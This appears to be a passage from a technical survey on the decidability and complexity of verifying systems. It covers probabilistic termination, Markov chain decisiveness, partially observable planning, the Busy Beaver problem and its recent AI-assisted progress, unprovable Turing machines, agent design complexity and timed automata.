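A process that is certain to stop with probability 1 can still have an infinite average running time. If t is the average number of steps from one item, then t = 1 + 2pt, because an added item doubles the remaining work. At p = 0.4 the average is 5 steps. At p = 0.5 the process still stops with probability 1, but the equation becomes t = 1 + t, which has no finite solution, so the average is infinite. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana trace this example to George Pólya's work of 1921.

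### Levels of the probabilistic questions

In *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination*, Kaminski and Katoen (2015) classified such questions for programs that toss coins. The first two rows of the table follow from their proofs. Each question is complete for its level. In the table, q is any fraction strictly between 0 and 1.

| Question | Level |
|---|---|
| Does the program stop with probability above q? | Σ1 |
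| Does it stop with probability at least q? | Π2 |
| Does it stop with probability 1? | Π2 |
| Is its average running time finite? | Σ2 |
| Is its average running time finite on every input? | Π3 |

A program can confirm that a system halts with probability above q by adding up the probabilities of halting runs until the total exceeds q. It can't confirm an upper limit this way, because runs it hasn't yet followed may still add to the total.

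Chance does not make safety harder to decide. Any run that leaves the safe set does so after finitely many steps, which have positive probability, so staying safe with probability 1 is the same as being safe in every run. Staying safe with probability at least q is also in Π1, because it is the negation of leaving the safe set with probability above 1 − q.

A program stops with probability 1 when, for every positive margin, there is a number of steps after which the chance that it is still running is below that margin. This condition has Π2 form. To prove Π2-completeness, Kaminski and Katoen take any program Q and build a program that chooses an input by tossing coins and then runs Q on it. Every input has a positive probability of being chosen, so the new program stops with probability 1 exactly when Q halts on all inputs.

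A program's average running time is the sum, over all k, of the probability that the program is still running after k steps. This sum is finite exactly when there is a bound such that, for all n, the first n terms add up to no more than that bound. This condition has the form "there is ... for all ...", so whether the average running time is finite is a Σ2 question.

The completeness proof uses a program that simulates Q on inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on in turn. After each simulated step it tosses a coin and stops on tails. Whenever Q halts on the current input, the program idles for 2^x steps before moving on, where x is the number of tosses so far. The program is still running after x tosses with probability 1/2^x, so each idle period adds 1 to the average running time. If Q halts on every input, there are infinitely many possible idle periods and the average is infinite. If Q fails to halt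 on some input, the program never gets past that input and the average is finite. The program stops with probability 1 in both cases.

Neither level contains the other. A device that decided the halting problem could confirm every case of finite average running time, but not every case of stopping with probability 1.

Whether the average running time is finite becomes a question at a much higher level of undecidability when the environment also makes choices. Suppose the environment may prolong a run as often as it likes, but each time a coin ends the run with probability 1/2. If the run survives k rounds and the environment then lets the agent work, the agent has to unload 4^k items. The average running time is therefore at least 4^k/2^k, or 2^k. This average is finite for every k, but no single bound covers all k. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana proved that deciding whether the average is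 finite for every policy of the environment is Π1-1-complete, whereas deciding whether one bound covers all policies is only Σ2-complete. Because the coin prevents the environment from prolonging the run forever, the environment in effect picks any whole number. A ranking function therefore needs ordinals, as with the delivery of any size.

### Decisive Markov chains

Engineers often need only an approximate probability. For the walk at p = 0.6, a program that follows all runs computes that the bin empties with probability 0.4 within one step, 0.496 within three and about 0.542 within five. These lower bounds rise towards 2/3, but the program gives no upper bound below 1, because every unfinished run could still empty the bin.

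*Decisive Markov Chains* (Abdulla, Ben Henda and Mayr, 2007) gives a condition that provides the missing bound. A chain is decisive for a goal if, with probability 1, it reaches either the goal or a state from which the goal is unreachable. A program can add up the probabilities of finite runs that end in each of these two ways. The probability of reaching the goal lies between the first total and 1 minus the second, and decisiveness ensures that the gap between these bounds shrinks to 0. The method also requires an algorithm that decides whether the goal is reachable from a given state. The random walk is decisive exactly when p is at most 1/2.

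Either of two properties makes a chain decisive:

- From every state, the chain reaches some fixed finite set with probability 1. It then keeps returning to this set, and each return gives it a new chance of reaching the goal.
- There is a fixed α above 0 such that every state that can reach the goal does so with probability at least α.

Message queues have the first property if each waiting message has a fixed chance of being lost at every step, since long queues lose many messages and the system keeps returning to states with short queues. Vector addition systems with fixed weights for their random steps have the second property if extra items can never undo the goal, as with "at least five items in bin A". Turing machines also have the second property if noise can change any tape symbol at every step and the goal depends only on the machine's current instruction. A program can decide whether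 these noisy machines reach the goal with probability 1, although no program can decide whether an ordinary Turing machine reaches a given instruction.

Abdulla and colleagues proved that for vector addition systems and goals of this kind, no algorithm can decide whether the probability is exactly 1. A program can approximate the probability as closely as anyone likes, but knowing that it lies between 0.999 and 1 doesn't settle whether it is exactly 1.

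Sampling also depends on the chain being decisive. A sampler simulates many random runs, stops each one when it reaches the goal or can no longer reach it, and counts the successes. In *Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains*, Barbot, Bouyer and Haddad (2024) proved that this procedure finishes with probability 1 exactly when the chain is decisive. By their formula, about 424,000 runs are enough for a 99 per cent confidence interval of width 0.01. In their experiments, sampling was generally several orders of magnitude faster than following all runs, but its answer has a small chance of being wrong.

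Barbot and colleagues also treat some chains that aren't decisive, by sampling from a changed chain and correcting for the change. In the walk at p = 0.6, for example, we can exchange the probabilities so that the stock rises with probability 0.4 and falls with probability 0.6. The bin then empties with probability 1. Every run that empties it has one more fall than rise, so its original probability is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 of its new one. Each sampled run therefore counts as 2/3, and the average, which estimates the original probability of emptying, is exactly 2/3. In general the method needs a simpler chain with suitable known probabilities to guide the change.

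Decisiveness guarantees that the calculation ends but puts no bound on how long it takes. Faure, Finkel and Ye (2026), in *Quantitative Reachability Properties Beyond Decisiveness*, give conditions under which a program can calculate in advance how many steps to follow. Suppose that from every state the chain has at least a 1/4 chance of either reaching the goal or losing all access to it within ten steps. After 250 steps, the chance that it has done neither is at most (3/4)^25, or about 0.00075. The number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. A single number of steps that works for all starting states exists exactly when the chain has a uniform guarantee of this kind.

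Vector addition systems with such goals have this guarantee. For lossy queues, the number of steps also grows with the logarithm of the starting state's size. The walk at p = 0.5 is decisive but much slower. Its chance of still running after n steps is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so reaching a margin of 0.001 takes more than 600,000 steps.

Finkel and colleagues proved that decisiveness is undecidable for counter machines with random steps, even if each step has a constant weight. It is decidable for a large class of machines with one counter, if the weights are polynomials in the counter's value.

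### Acting without seeing the state

An agent that chooses actions in an infinite random system may have no best strategy. Suppose it can raise a counter n for as long as it likes and then gamble, reaching the goal with probability 1 − 1/2^n. It can get this probability as close to 1 as it likes, but it could always do better by raising the counter further before gambling, and if it never gambles, it never reaches the goal. Mayr and Munday (2022), in *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs*, point out that optimal strategies may not exist even for simple reachability.

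If the agent sees the state of a finite system, a polynomial-time program can find a best policy for reaching a goal. This changes if the agent sees only part of the state. Chatterjee and Chmelík, in *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics*, define the usual model, a partially observable Markov decision process. It has finitely many states, actions and observations, and each action moves the system at random. Several states may produce the same observation, so the agent has to act on the history of its actions and observations.

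The agent can summarise this history as a probability for each state, and this summary can take infinitely many values. Suppose a box is equally likely to be in bin A or bin B, and a sensor reports the right bin with probability 3/4. One report of "A" raises the probability of A to 3/4, a second raises it to 9/10 and a third to 27/28. A report of "B" cancels one report of "A". If there are k more reports of "A" than of "B", the odds in favour of A are 3^k to 1. The probability therefore works as an unlimited counter, even though the system has only two hidden states.

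### From automata to plans

Blondel and Tsitsiklis used probabilistic automata, which are machines that move between states at random, for their result about matrix products. Such an automaton accepts a word if it is in one of certain states after reading the word. No algorithm can decide, for every automaton and threshold, whether there is a word that the automaton accepts with probability above the threshold.

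Madani, Hanks and Condon applied the theorem to planning in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (1999). Letters become actions, and accepting states become the goal. The agent receives no observations, so its plan is a fixed list of actions, which corresponds to a word. It is therefore undecidable whether some plan succeeds with probability above the threshold, even though the system has finitely many states.

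The theorem about automata has a short proof from the Post correspondence problem, in which two texts built from word pairs have to agree. Chatterjee (2009), in *Probabilistic Automata on Infinite Words*, extends this proof to runs that never end. For finite words it works as follows:

1. Write each text with the digits 1 to 9 and read it backwards after a decimal point, so that 12 becomes 0.21. An automaton with states 0 and 1 stores the text as its probability of being in state 1.
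2. To append a word with value v and ℓ digits, the automaton moves to state 1 with probability v from state 0 and v + 1/10^ℓ from state 1. If the old value was x, the new value is v + x/10^ℓ. Appending 1 to 12, for instance, gives 0.1 + 0.021 = 0.121.
3. Let two such automata store the two texts as x and y. Toss a coin. On heads, accept if the first is in state 1, and on tails, accept if the second is in state 0. The probability of accepting is 1/2 + (x − y)/2.
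4. Run an independent copy with x and y exchanged, and require both to accept. The probability is now 1/4 − (x − y)²/4, which is 1/4 if the texts agree and less if they differ.
5. Run this machine with probability 1/2. Otherwise, accept any non-empty sequence of pairs with a tiny probability that shrinks quickly with its length, too quickly to make up for a difference between the texts. The total exceeds 1/8 exactly when a non-empty sequence makes the texts agree.

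The texts can be arbitrarily long because the probabilities can be arbitrarily precise. This precision is irrelevant if the agent must succeed with probability 1. Success then depends only on which states are possible, and a finite system has only finitely many sets of possible states.

### What remains computable

For a finite system that the agent can't observe, the answers are as follows:

| Question | Decidable? |
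|---|---|
| Does some plan of a given length succeed with probability above q? | Yes |
| Does some finite plan succeed with probability 1? | Yes |
| Does some finite plan succeed with probability above q? | No, but semi-decidable |
| Do success probabilities get as close to 1 as one likes? | No |
| Can the agent stay safe forever with probability 1? | Yes |
| Can the agent stay safe forever with probability above q? | No |

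Limiting a plan's length leaves finitely many plans to try. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* shows that testing and finding small plans can still be very hard. Some versions of these problems are complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

No general algorithm can compute the highest success probability, even approximately. Chatterjee and Chmelík cite a theorem about automata for which either some word is accepted with probability at least 1 − ε or every word is accepted with probability at most ε. For any fixed ε between 0 and 1/2, no algorithm can decide which is the case. An estimate with an error of at most 0.4 would decide it for ε = 0.01, because it would separate 0.01 from 0.99, so no general algorithm can produce even that estimate.

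Discounting makes approximation possible. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward is worth 90 per cent of the same reward one step earlier. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, all rewards after the first 66 steps are together worth less than 0.01. A program can therefore find the best total to within 0.01 by trying all policies for 66 steps, though there may be far too many to try in practice. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) accordingly limits its theorem about approximation to objectives without discounting. The exact question of whether some policy earns more than a given discounted total remains undecidable. A program can answer it by computing ever better approximations unless the best possible total equals the threshold.

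Limiting the agent's memory can also make a question decidable. Chatterjee and Chmelík studied agents that must achieve a long-run average reward of 1, the maximum, with probability 1. If policies may use unlimited memory, no algorithm can decide whether a suitable one exists. If policies may use only finite memory, the question is decidable in exponential time, because a policy for a system with s states and a actions never needs more than 2^(3s + a) memory states. If the required average is below 1, the question is undecidable even for policies with finite memory.

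## One system compared with all systems

The undecidability theorems are about infinite classes of systems. For one fixed system, a program that gives the correct answer always exists. For example, a particular warehouse agent with a particular starting stock either reaches the loading dock at some point or never does. One program prints "yes", another prints "no", and one of them is right. The question is therefore decidable, even if nobody knows which program is correct. The same holds for a million systems, because some finite table contains all the correct answers.

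For any single program, some correct method can tell whether it halts. Suppose that a program D tests whether other programs halt. Its answers "yes" and "no" are always right, but it may also answer "unknown". As in the proof for the halting problem, we can build a program G that does the opposite of whatever D predicts about it, and let G run forever if D answers "unknown". Either definite answer about G would be wrong, so D must answer "unknown", and G runs forever. Having proved this, we can add the right answer for G to D as a special case. The improved D answers "unknown" for a new program, which we can find and add in the same way, and we can repeat this without end.

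### Goldbach's conjecture as a safety question

Deciding whether one system is safe can be as hard as solving an open problem in mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. An agent could test these numbers in turn (4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5 and so on) and enter a forbidden area if it ever found one that is not the sum of two primes. Each test ends, because there are only finitely many smaller primes to try. The agent is safe exactly when the conjecture is true, which is still unknown.

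Researchers have built this agent as a Turing machine that halts when it finds a counterexample. They measure the machine's size by its number of internal states, which correspond to the numbered lines of the warehouse agent's program. An early version had 4,888 states, according to *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021). In *27-state Turing machine and Goldbach's conjecture*, Leng (2024) verified a much smaller version with Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Google DeepMind published the smallest version listed in BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids*, which has 21 states, in October 2026.

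This translation works for any Π1 statement. The twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, has the Π2 pattern instead, so it becomes a question about recurrence. BusyBeaverWiki lists an 18-state machine that returns to a marked state infinitely often exactly when the conjecture is true.

### The Riemann machine never halts

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeros of a function of complex numbers, but it has equivalent forms about whole numbers. Jeffrey Lagarias published one in 2002. For a whole number n above 1, let H be the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. The hypothesis is true exactly when the divisors of every such n add up to less than H + e^H · ln H. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28, and the limit is about 28.3. A program can check one number after another and halt at the first failure.

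In 2016 Yuri Matiyasevich and Stefan O'Rear built a machine with 744 states that halts exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is false. Joseph Shunia reduced the number to 120 in September 2026, and Google DeepMind reduced it to 95 in October.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the AI model Claude and written as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists separate checks, including the successful compilation of all 175,187 modules.

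All three machines therefore run forever, which no simulation could have established. James Randels's 1965 dissertation describes an earlier example, a machine with fewer than 400 states that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. No one knew whether it would halt until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1994. Such proofs settle whether individual machines halt, but the halting problem for the whole class remains undecidable.

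### The Busy Beaver problem

The Busy Beaver problem, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, involves determining whether each Turing machine with a given number of states halts. The machines use the symbols 0 and 1 and start on a tape filled with 0s. S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that halts.

No program can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, we could decide whether any machine halts from a blank tape by running it for S(n) steps. A machine still running after that would never halt. But each value of S is a number, so for each n there is a program that prints S(n).

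The first four values of S(n) are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless", but Allen Brady published a proof of S(4) in 1983. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5). *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that S(5) = 47,176,870. The hard part was proving that every five-state machine that runs for longer never halts.

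The proof came from an online collaboration that Tristan Stérin started in 2022. Most contributors had no academic affiliation, and some were anonymous.

### Sorting 181,385,789 machines

A five-state machine has ten possible instructions, one for each combination of a state and a symbol the machine can read. Each instruction either gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and a next state, or is missing. The machine halts when it reaches a missing instruction. This allows 21^10, or about 16.7 trillion, machines.

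Most of the machines are duplicates for this purpose. The enumeration therefore starts with a machine that has no instructions and runs it until it reaches a missing instruction. It then creates a new machine for each possible instruction there and repeats the process with each one. Instructions that a machine never uses stay blank, and machines that differ only in the names of their states count once. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

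Blanchard and colleagues ran these machines through a series of deciders, their term for programs that always stop with the answer "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". Machines that one decider left unknown went to the next. The table gives a slightly simplified version of the sequence.

| Method | Proved never to halt | Proved to halt |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting loops | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 |
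| Invariants based on short stretches of tape | 6,005,142 | 0 |
| Invariants based on repeated words | 6,577 | 0 |
| Finite automata | 23 | 0 |
| Weighted finite automata | 17 | 0 |
| Simulation for up to 47,176,870 steps | 0 | 183 |
| Individual proofs | 13 | 0 |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 | 0 |
| Total | 133,005,895 | 48,379,894 |

The loop decider settled almost 97 per cent of the machines. It simulates a machine for a limited time, so it also finds most of those that halt. Some of the others return to an earlier configuration, with the same tape, position and internal state. Many more keep repeating the same behaviour further along the tape.

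The four methods after loop detection look for inductive invariants that contain no halting configuration. For example, a machine may sweep back and forth over a block of 1s, lengthen it at both ends, and halt only if it finds a gap in the block. It never repeats a configuration, but an unbroken block stays unbroken, so the machine never halts.

The methods differ in the sets they can describe. One restricts which short stretches of symbols may appear on the tape. Another uses patterns such as "01 repeated at least three times". Finite automata can describe any set that a program with a fixed amount of memory can recognise by reading the tape once. Weighted automata also keep a running total, so they can compare quantities that have no upper limit. Other programs had already found the 40 automata used in the final proof, which only checks that they are valid certificates.

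All these methods failed on thirteen machines. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before entering an infinite loop. Another counts in a number system based on the Fibonacci numbers. *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024) is devoted entirely to proving that one machine never halts, and the computer-checked version of that proof has almost 7,000 lines.

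### The Coq proof

An anonymous contributor known as mxdys released the complete proof in 2024. It is written for Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq, which checks every step. The proof includes programs for the enumeration and the deciders, and proofs that these programs are correct. Coq runs the programs on all the machines in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

A reader who trusts Coq has to check only a 121-line file that defines Turing machines and states the theorem. Brady's proof for four states required more trust, because he had examined printouts of the last machines' behaviour and concluded "to the author's satisfaction" that none would stop. The Coq project confirmed his value. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) records that Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate most of the five-state proof into Lean in July 2026, and that the translation was extended to the remaining two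 machines later that month.

The result gives a simple algorithm for the halting problem restricted to five-state machines on a blank tape. The algorithm runs the machine for 47,176,870 steps, and if the machine hasn't halted by then, it never will.

### Six states

With six states, the enumeration contains about 33 billion machines. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed 608 as unsettled on 30 October 2026 if machines with equivalent behaviour count as one, or 1,303 if they count separately.

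Progress had sped up over the previous months, partly because of AI. The count was 1,064 at the start of August. According to BusyBeaverWiki, mxdys used a language model that month to write proofs for 20 machines, and the model also helped find settings with which existing deciders settled ten more. In September the count fell from 999 to 797, and the growing use of AI solvers was a large factor, according to BusyBeaverWiki.

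Some six-state machines do halt, but only after more steps than any computer could simulate one by one. The current record is large enough to be described with towers of powers of 2. A tower of three 2s is 2^(2^2) = 16, and a tower of four is 2^16 = 65,536. Let N be the value of a tower of 65,536 2s. The record machine runs for more steps than the value of a tower of N 2s. Contributors established this by proving general rules for how the machine changes its tape, then applying those rules instead of simulating each step.

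### Antihydra

Whether some other six-state machines halt depends on problems that seem very hard. The best known of these machines is Antihydra. In June 2024 mxdys and another contributor, Racheline, worked out what it does, but nobody has proved whether it ever halts. It starts from 8 and repeatedly applies a rule similar to the Collatz rule, in which an even number x becomes 3x/2 and an odd number x becomes (3x − 1)/2. It halts if, at any point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

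We can track this with a balance that starts at 0, rises by 2 for every even number and falls by 1 for every odd number. Antihydra halts if the balance drops below 0.

| Number | Even or odd | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | even | 2 |
| 12 | even | 4 |
| 18 | even | 6 |
| 27 | odd | 5 |
| 40 | even | 7 |
| 60 | even | 9 |
| 90 | even | 11 |
| 135 | odd | 10 |

The next number is (3 · 135 − 1)/2 = 202, which raises the balance to 12.

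If even and odd numbers came up like heads and tails, the balance would be a random walk that tends upwards. Let r be the probability that it ever falls below its present value. With probability 1/2 it falls by 1 immediately. Otherwise it rises by 2 and then has to drop a net 3, which has probability r³, so r = 1/2 + r³/2. The relevant solution is r = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. From a balance of 10, the walk has to drop a net 11 to get below 0, which has probability r¹¹, or about 0.5 per cent.

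In simulations, the balance has passed one billion. From this, Blanchard and colleagues estimate the chance that Antihydra ever halts at about 4.84 × 10^−224,394,395. The estimate isn't a proof, because the numbers follow a fixed rule and only look random. Blanchard and colleagues warn that a poor probabilistic model can predict that a machine will certainly halt when it provably never does.

BusyBeaverWiki uses the term "Cryptids" for machines such as Antihydra. By the same kind of reasoning, some other Cryptids almost certainly halt, and one six-state machine has an estimated 2/5 chance of halting. Nobody can determine S(6) without settling whether each six-state Cryptid halts. Blanchard and colleagues predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of S(6), though they acknowledged that earlier predictions had failed.

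### Machines beyond the reach of a theory

A proof that a machine never halts has to start from axioms. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of proof. It is computably axiomatised if a program can recognise its axioms, which lets another program list all its proofs. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

For every consistent, computably axiomatised theory T that contains basic arithmetic, some machine never halts but T can't prove that it never halts. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* describes such a machine, M, which goes through all the proofs in T and halts if it finds a proof that M never halts. M can refer to itself because a program can use its own text, by a standard theorem.

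Suppose T proved that M never halts. M would eventually find this proof and halt. Basic arithmetic is enough to verify any finished computation, so T would also prove that M halts, and T would be inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, it contains no proof that M never halts, so M searches forever.

If all of T's theorems are true, we can add "M never halts" as a new axiom. The stronger theory settles whether M halts, but there is another machine that runs forever and that the theory can't prove runs forever, just as the improved version of D fails on a new program.

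This problem never arises for a system that halts, because a record of the finished run proves that it halts. Similarly, if Goldbach's conjecture is false, basic arithmetic can verify a counterexample and so refute the conjecture. So if a theory containing basic arithmetic can be shown neither to prove nor to refute the conjecture, the conjecture is true.

Researchers usually build unprovable machines in another way, by searching a theory for a contradiction. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent theory of this kind, with enough arithmetic, can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that this search never ends. The most important case is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, in which mathematicians can express nearly all ordinary mathematics. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* gives the history of machines that ZF can't settle, if all its theorems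 about arithmetic are true:

| Date | States | Discoverer |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 7,910 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| May 2016 | 748 | Stefan O'Rear |
| August 2025 | 432 | Andrew Wade |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 | Mira, with ChatGPT |
| 21 October 2026 | 215 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

An even smaller machine, with 192 states, is known for Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of whole numbers. It searches for a contradiction in New Foundations, an alternative set theory. A contributor found it with ChatGPT on 16 November 2026, according to a project report that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mastodon. New Foundations is stronger than Peano arithmetic, so Peano arithmetic can't prove that the search never ends, but ZF can because it is stronger still.

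These machines also limit which Busy Beaver values a theory can prove. Suppose ZF proved that S(215) is a particular number b. ZF could also verify that Reshetnikov's machine is still running after b steps. Together these facts would prove that the machine never halts, which ZF can't do if it is consistent. So if ZF is consistent, it can't prove the value of S(215).

The methods used to determine S(5) all work within ZF, so the smallest n for which ZF can't prove the value of S(n) is at least 6 and at most 215. Aaronson conjectured that ZF can't prove the value of S(20) and that Peano arithmetic can't prove the value of S(10).

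## Finite systems and systems with finite descriptions

Whether a machine in the Busy Beaver problem halts is hard to determine only because its tape is infinite. On a tape of ten cells, a five-state, two-symbol machine has 5 · 10 · 2^10 = 51,200 configurations. If it is still running on the tape after that many steps, it has repeated a configuration, so it will never halt.

In a finite system, a program can list all states and steps as a graph and then search that graph. A dead end counts here as a loop of one state.

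| Question | The answer is "yes" if |
|---|---|
| Can the agent reach the goal? | some path leads from the start to the goal |
| Must it reach the goal? | no path leads to a loop without passing the goal |
| Can it always still reach the goal? | every state that it can enter before the goal has a path to the goal |
| Is the system safe? | no path leads out of the safe set |
| Does some run return to the dock infinitely often? | some path leads to a loop through the dock |
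| Does every run do so? | no path leads to a loop that avoids the dock |

Each test takes time roughly proportional to the size of the graph, as does the backward marking that determines whether the agent can force the goal. However, some questions that combine chance with hidden information remain undecidable even for finite systems.

### Environments that remember

In *The computational complexity of agent design problems*, Wooldridge (2000) asked whether one can build an agent that is certain to succeed at a given task in a given environment. An achievement task requires the agent to bring about one of a set of goal states, and a maintenance task requires it to avoid a set of bad states. The environment has finitely many states, but its response to an action may depend on everything that has happened so far. For example, the agent may be unable to perform the same action twice. A polynomial-time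 program computes the possible next states from the history.

Wooldridge proved that, with a limit on the number of actions, both kinds of task are PSPACE-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge (2003), in *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents*, report two easier cases. If the environment always has only one possible response, the problem is NP-complete. If the environment's response depends only on the current state and action, the problem is solvable in polynomial time, because the system is then an ordinary finite graph.

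One construction shows where the difficulty comes from. The agent chooses "true" or "false" for a variable x1, the environment does the same for y1, then the agent for x2, and so on. At the end, the environment evaluates a logical formula and moves to the goal if the formula is true. An agent with perfect memory can base each choice on all earlier ones. Deciding whether it can win is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

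A policy for such an agent may need an exponentially long table. Laurence and colleagues therefore also considered reactive agents, which see only the current state and need a table with one action per state. Suppose the formula says that x2 equals y1. An agent with a memory wins by copying y1, but a reactive agent can no longer see y1 when it chooses x2. It has to fix all its choices in advance, so the question becomes whether some set of choices works for all choices by the environment. This problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a ranking like that of Σ1, Π1 and Π2 in which the objects quantified over must have polynomial length. It stays at that level if the agent remembers a fixed number of recent steps.

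Stewart's *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems* works out how the difficulty depends on the numbers of states and actions. Each problem in the table is complete for the class shown, and the results are the same for achievement and maintenance. The limit b counts towards the size of the input.

| States | Actions | At most b actions per run | At most 2^b actions per run |
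|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any number | trivial | trivial |
| 2 | 1 | P | DEXPTIME |
| 2 | 2 or more | NP | NEXPTIME |
| 3 or more | 1 | co-NP | co-NEXPTIME |
| 3 or more | 2 or more | PSPACE | NEXPSPACE |

P contains the problems solvable in polynomial time. In NP, every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, and in co-NP every "no" answer has one. The last column lists the corresponding classes with exponential limits. Stewart included them because b actions may be too short a time for a maintenance task. A problem that is complete for any of these exponential classes provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

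The rows of the table follow from whether the agent and the environment have real choices. With two states, one of them the goal, the environment stays in the other state until the task is finished. The agent learns nothing from observing it, so a list of b actions is both a complete plan and a certificate. With only one action, the agent has no choices, and a single run that misses the goal is a certificate for "no". With three states and two actions, the environment can show its choices by moving between the two states that aren't the goal, and the agent can respond.

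Stewart notes that maintenance becomes undecidable if runs have no limit, by a reduction from the halting problem. Two states and one action are enough. After n actions, the environment simulates a program M for n steps and enters the bad state if M has halted. Although the environment has only two states, the history grows forever and serves as an unlimited counter. If the bad state is replaced by a goal state, the same reduction shows that achievement is undecidable.

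### Finite but too large to search

Every real computer has a finite memory, so in principle we can decide whether a program running on it is safe. A program with m bits of memory, including its place in the code, has at most 2^m states. If it has not performed a forbidden operation after 2^m steps, it has repeated a state and will never perform one. Running the program for 2^m steps therefore settles whether it is safe. At a billion steps per second, this takes 18 minutes for m = 40 but 38 million years for m = 80.

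A cleverer checker might read the program's text and answer sooner. Pérez-Acle proved that no always-correct checker can do this for every program. Let D be a checker that receives a program and a time budget T, and always answers correctly whether the program performs the forbidden operation within T steps. For each T, there is a program d_T that works as follows:

1. Run D on the text of d_T and the budget T, without doing anything visible.
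2. If D answers "permitted", perform the forbidden operation.
3. If D answers "forbidden", stop.

As in the proof for the halting problem, the program d_T does the opposite of what D predicts. If D answered early enough for d_T to act on the answer within T steps, D would be wrong. Since D is always correct, running it on d_T must use up essentially all T steps.

The proof assumes that a program can refer to its own text and can simulate another program without slowing it down too much. If simulating t steps of D takes at most c · t steps, D needs roughly T/c steps to judge d_T. A greater slowdown gives a weaker bound. For example, if the simulation takes t² steps, D needs only about √T steps. The text of d_T is short because it consists of a fixed part and a specification of T, which takes about 80 bits for T = 2^80.

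In the worst case, therefore, an always-correct check takes about as long as running the program for T steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden operation. A checker that is faster on every program must sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer. The theorem does not bound the average time, and most programs may be easy to check.

The theorem also has a gap for programs with finite memory. The program d_T contains a copy of D, so it may need more than m bits. For programs that fit into m bits, Pérez-Acle proved that D needs more than m − c bits of memory, where c depends on the length of D. A checker with more memory than the programs it checks can satisfy this condition. However, deciding whether a program with m bits of memory is safe is PSPACE-complete, so a checker that always answers in polynomial time exists only if P = PSPACE.

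### Clocks that fall into regions

Some infinite systems behave like finite ones because many of their states have the same future. The best-known example is the timed automaton, which Alur and Dill (1994) studied in *A theory of timed automata*. It has finitely many locations and some real-valued clocks that all run at the same speed. A step from one location to another may require a clock's value to lie in a certain range and may reset clocks to 0.

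Suppose a robot presses a button, which resets the clock x to 0. The robot can go through a door when x is at least 1 and at most 2, and it can press the button again at any time. The only constants in the rules are 1 and 2, and they divide the clock's values into six regions:

```
x = 0           1           2
    ●-----------●-----------●----------->
    a     b     c     d     e      f
```

Regions a, c and e are the single values 0, 1 and 2. Region b lies between 0 and 1, d lies between 1 and 2, and f contains everything above 2. As time passes, the clock moves from a to f in order and then stays in f. The door is open in c, d and e, and pressing the button leads back to a.

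The clock values 0.3 and 0.7 both belong to region b. The robot has to wait longer for the door from 0.3 than from 0.7, but it can go through the same regions and take the same steps in the same order. A program can therefore replace the infinitely many clock values with six regions and search a finite graph.

With several clocks, a region must also specify which clock will reach its next whole number first. The state where x is 0.3 and y is 0.7 is in a different region from the state where x is 0.7 and y is 0.3, because y reaches 1 first in one and x does in the other. Alur and Dill's example with two clocks, where the largest constant is 2 for x and 1 for y, has 28 regions: 6 points, 14 line segments and 8 open areas. In general, n clocks with largest constants c1, ..., cn have at most n! · 2^n · (2c1 + 2) · ... · (2cn + 2) regions. For ten clocks, each with largest constant 10, this limit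 is about 10^23.

A program can search the region graph while storing one region at a time, which takes polynomial memory. Alur and Dill proved that deciding whether a timed automaton has an infinite run that visits certain locations infinitely often is PSPACE-complete. Deciding whether it can reach a location or whether it stays safe is also PSPACE-complete. If the agent and the environment take turns, backward marking on the region graph determines in exponential time whether the agent can force the system to reach a goal.

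Recurrence needs one extra check, because a loop in the region graph may be possible only if infinitely many steps fit into a finite time. For example, a system might keep resetting y while x is never reset and stays below 1. All the steps together would then have to take less than 1 unit of time. Alur and Dill therefore accept a loop only if each clock, at some point in the loop, is either at 0 or above its largest constant. They proved that the steps can then be spread over unlimited time.

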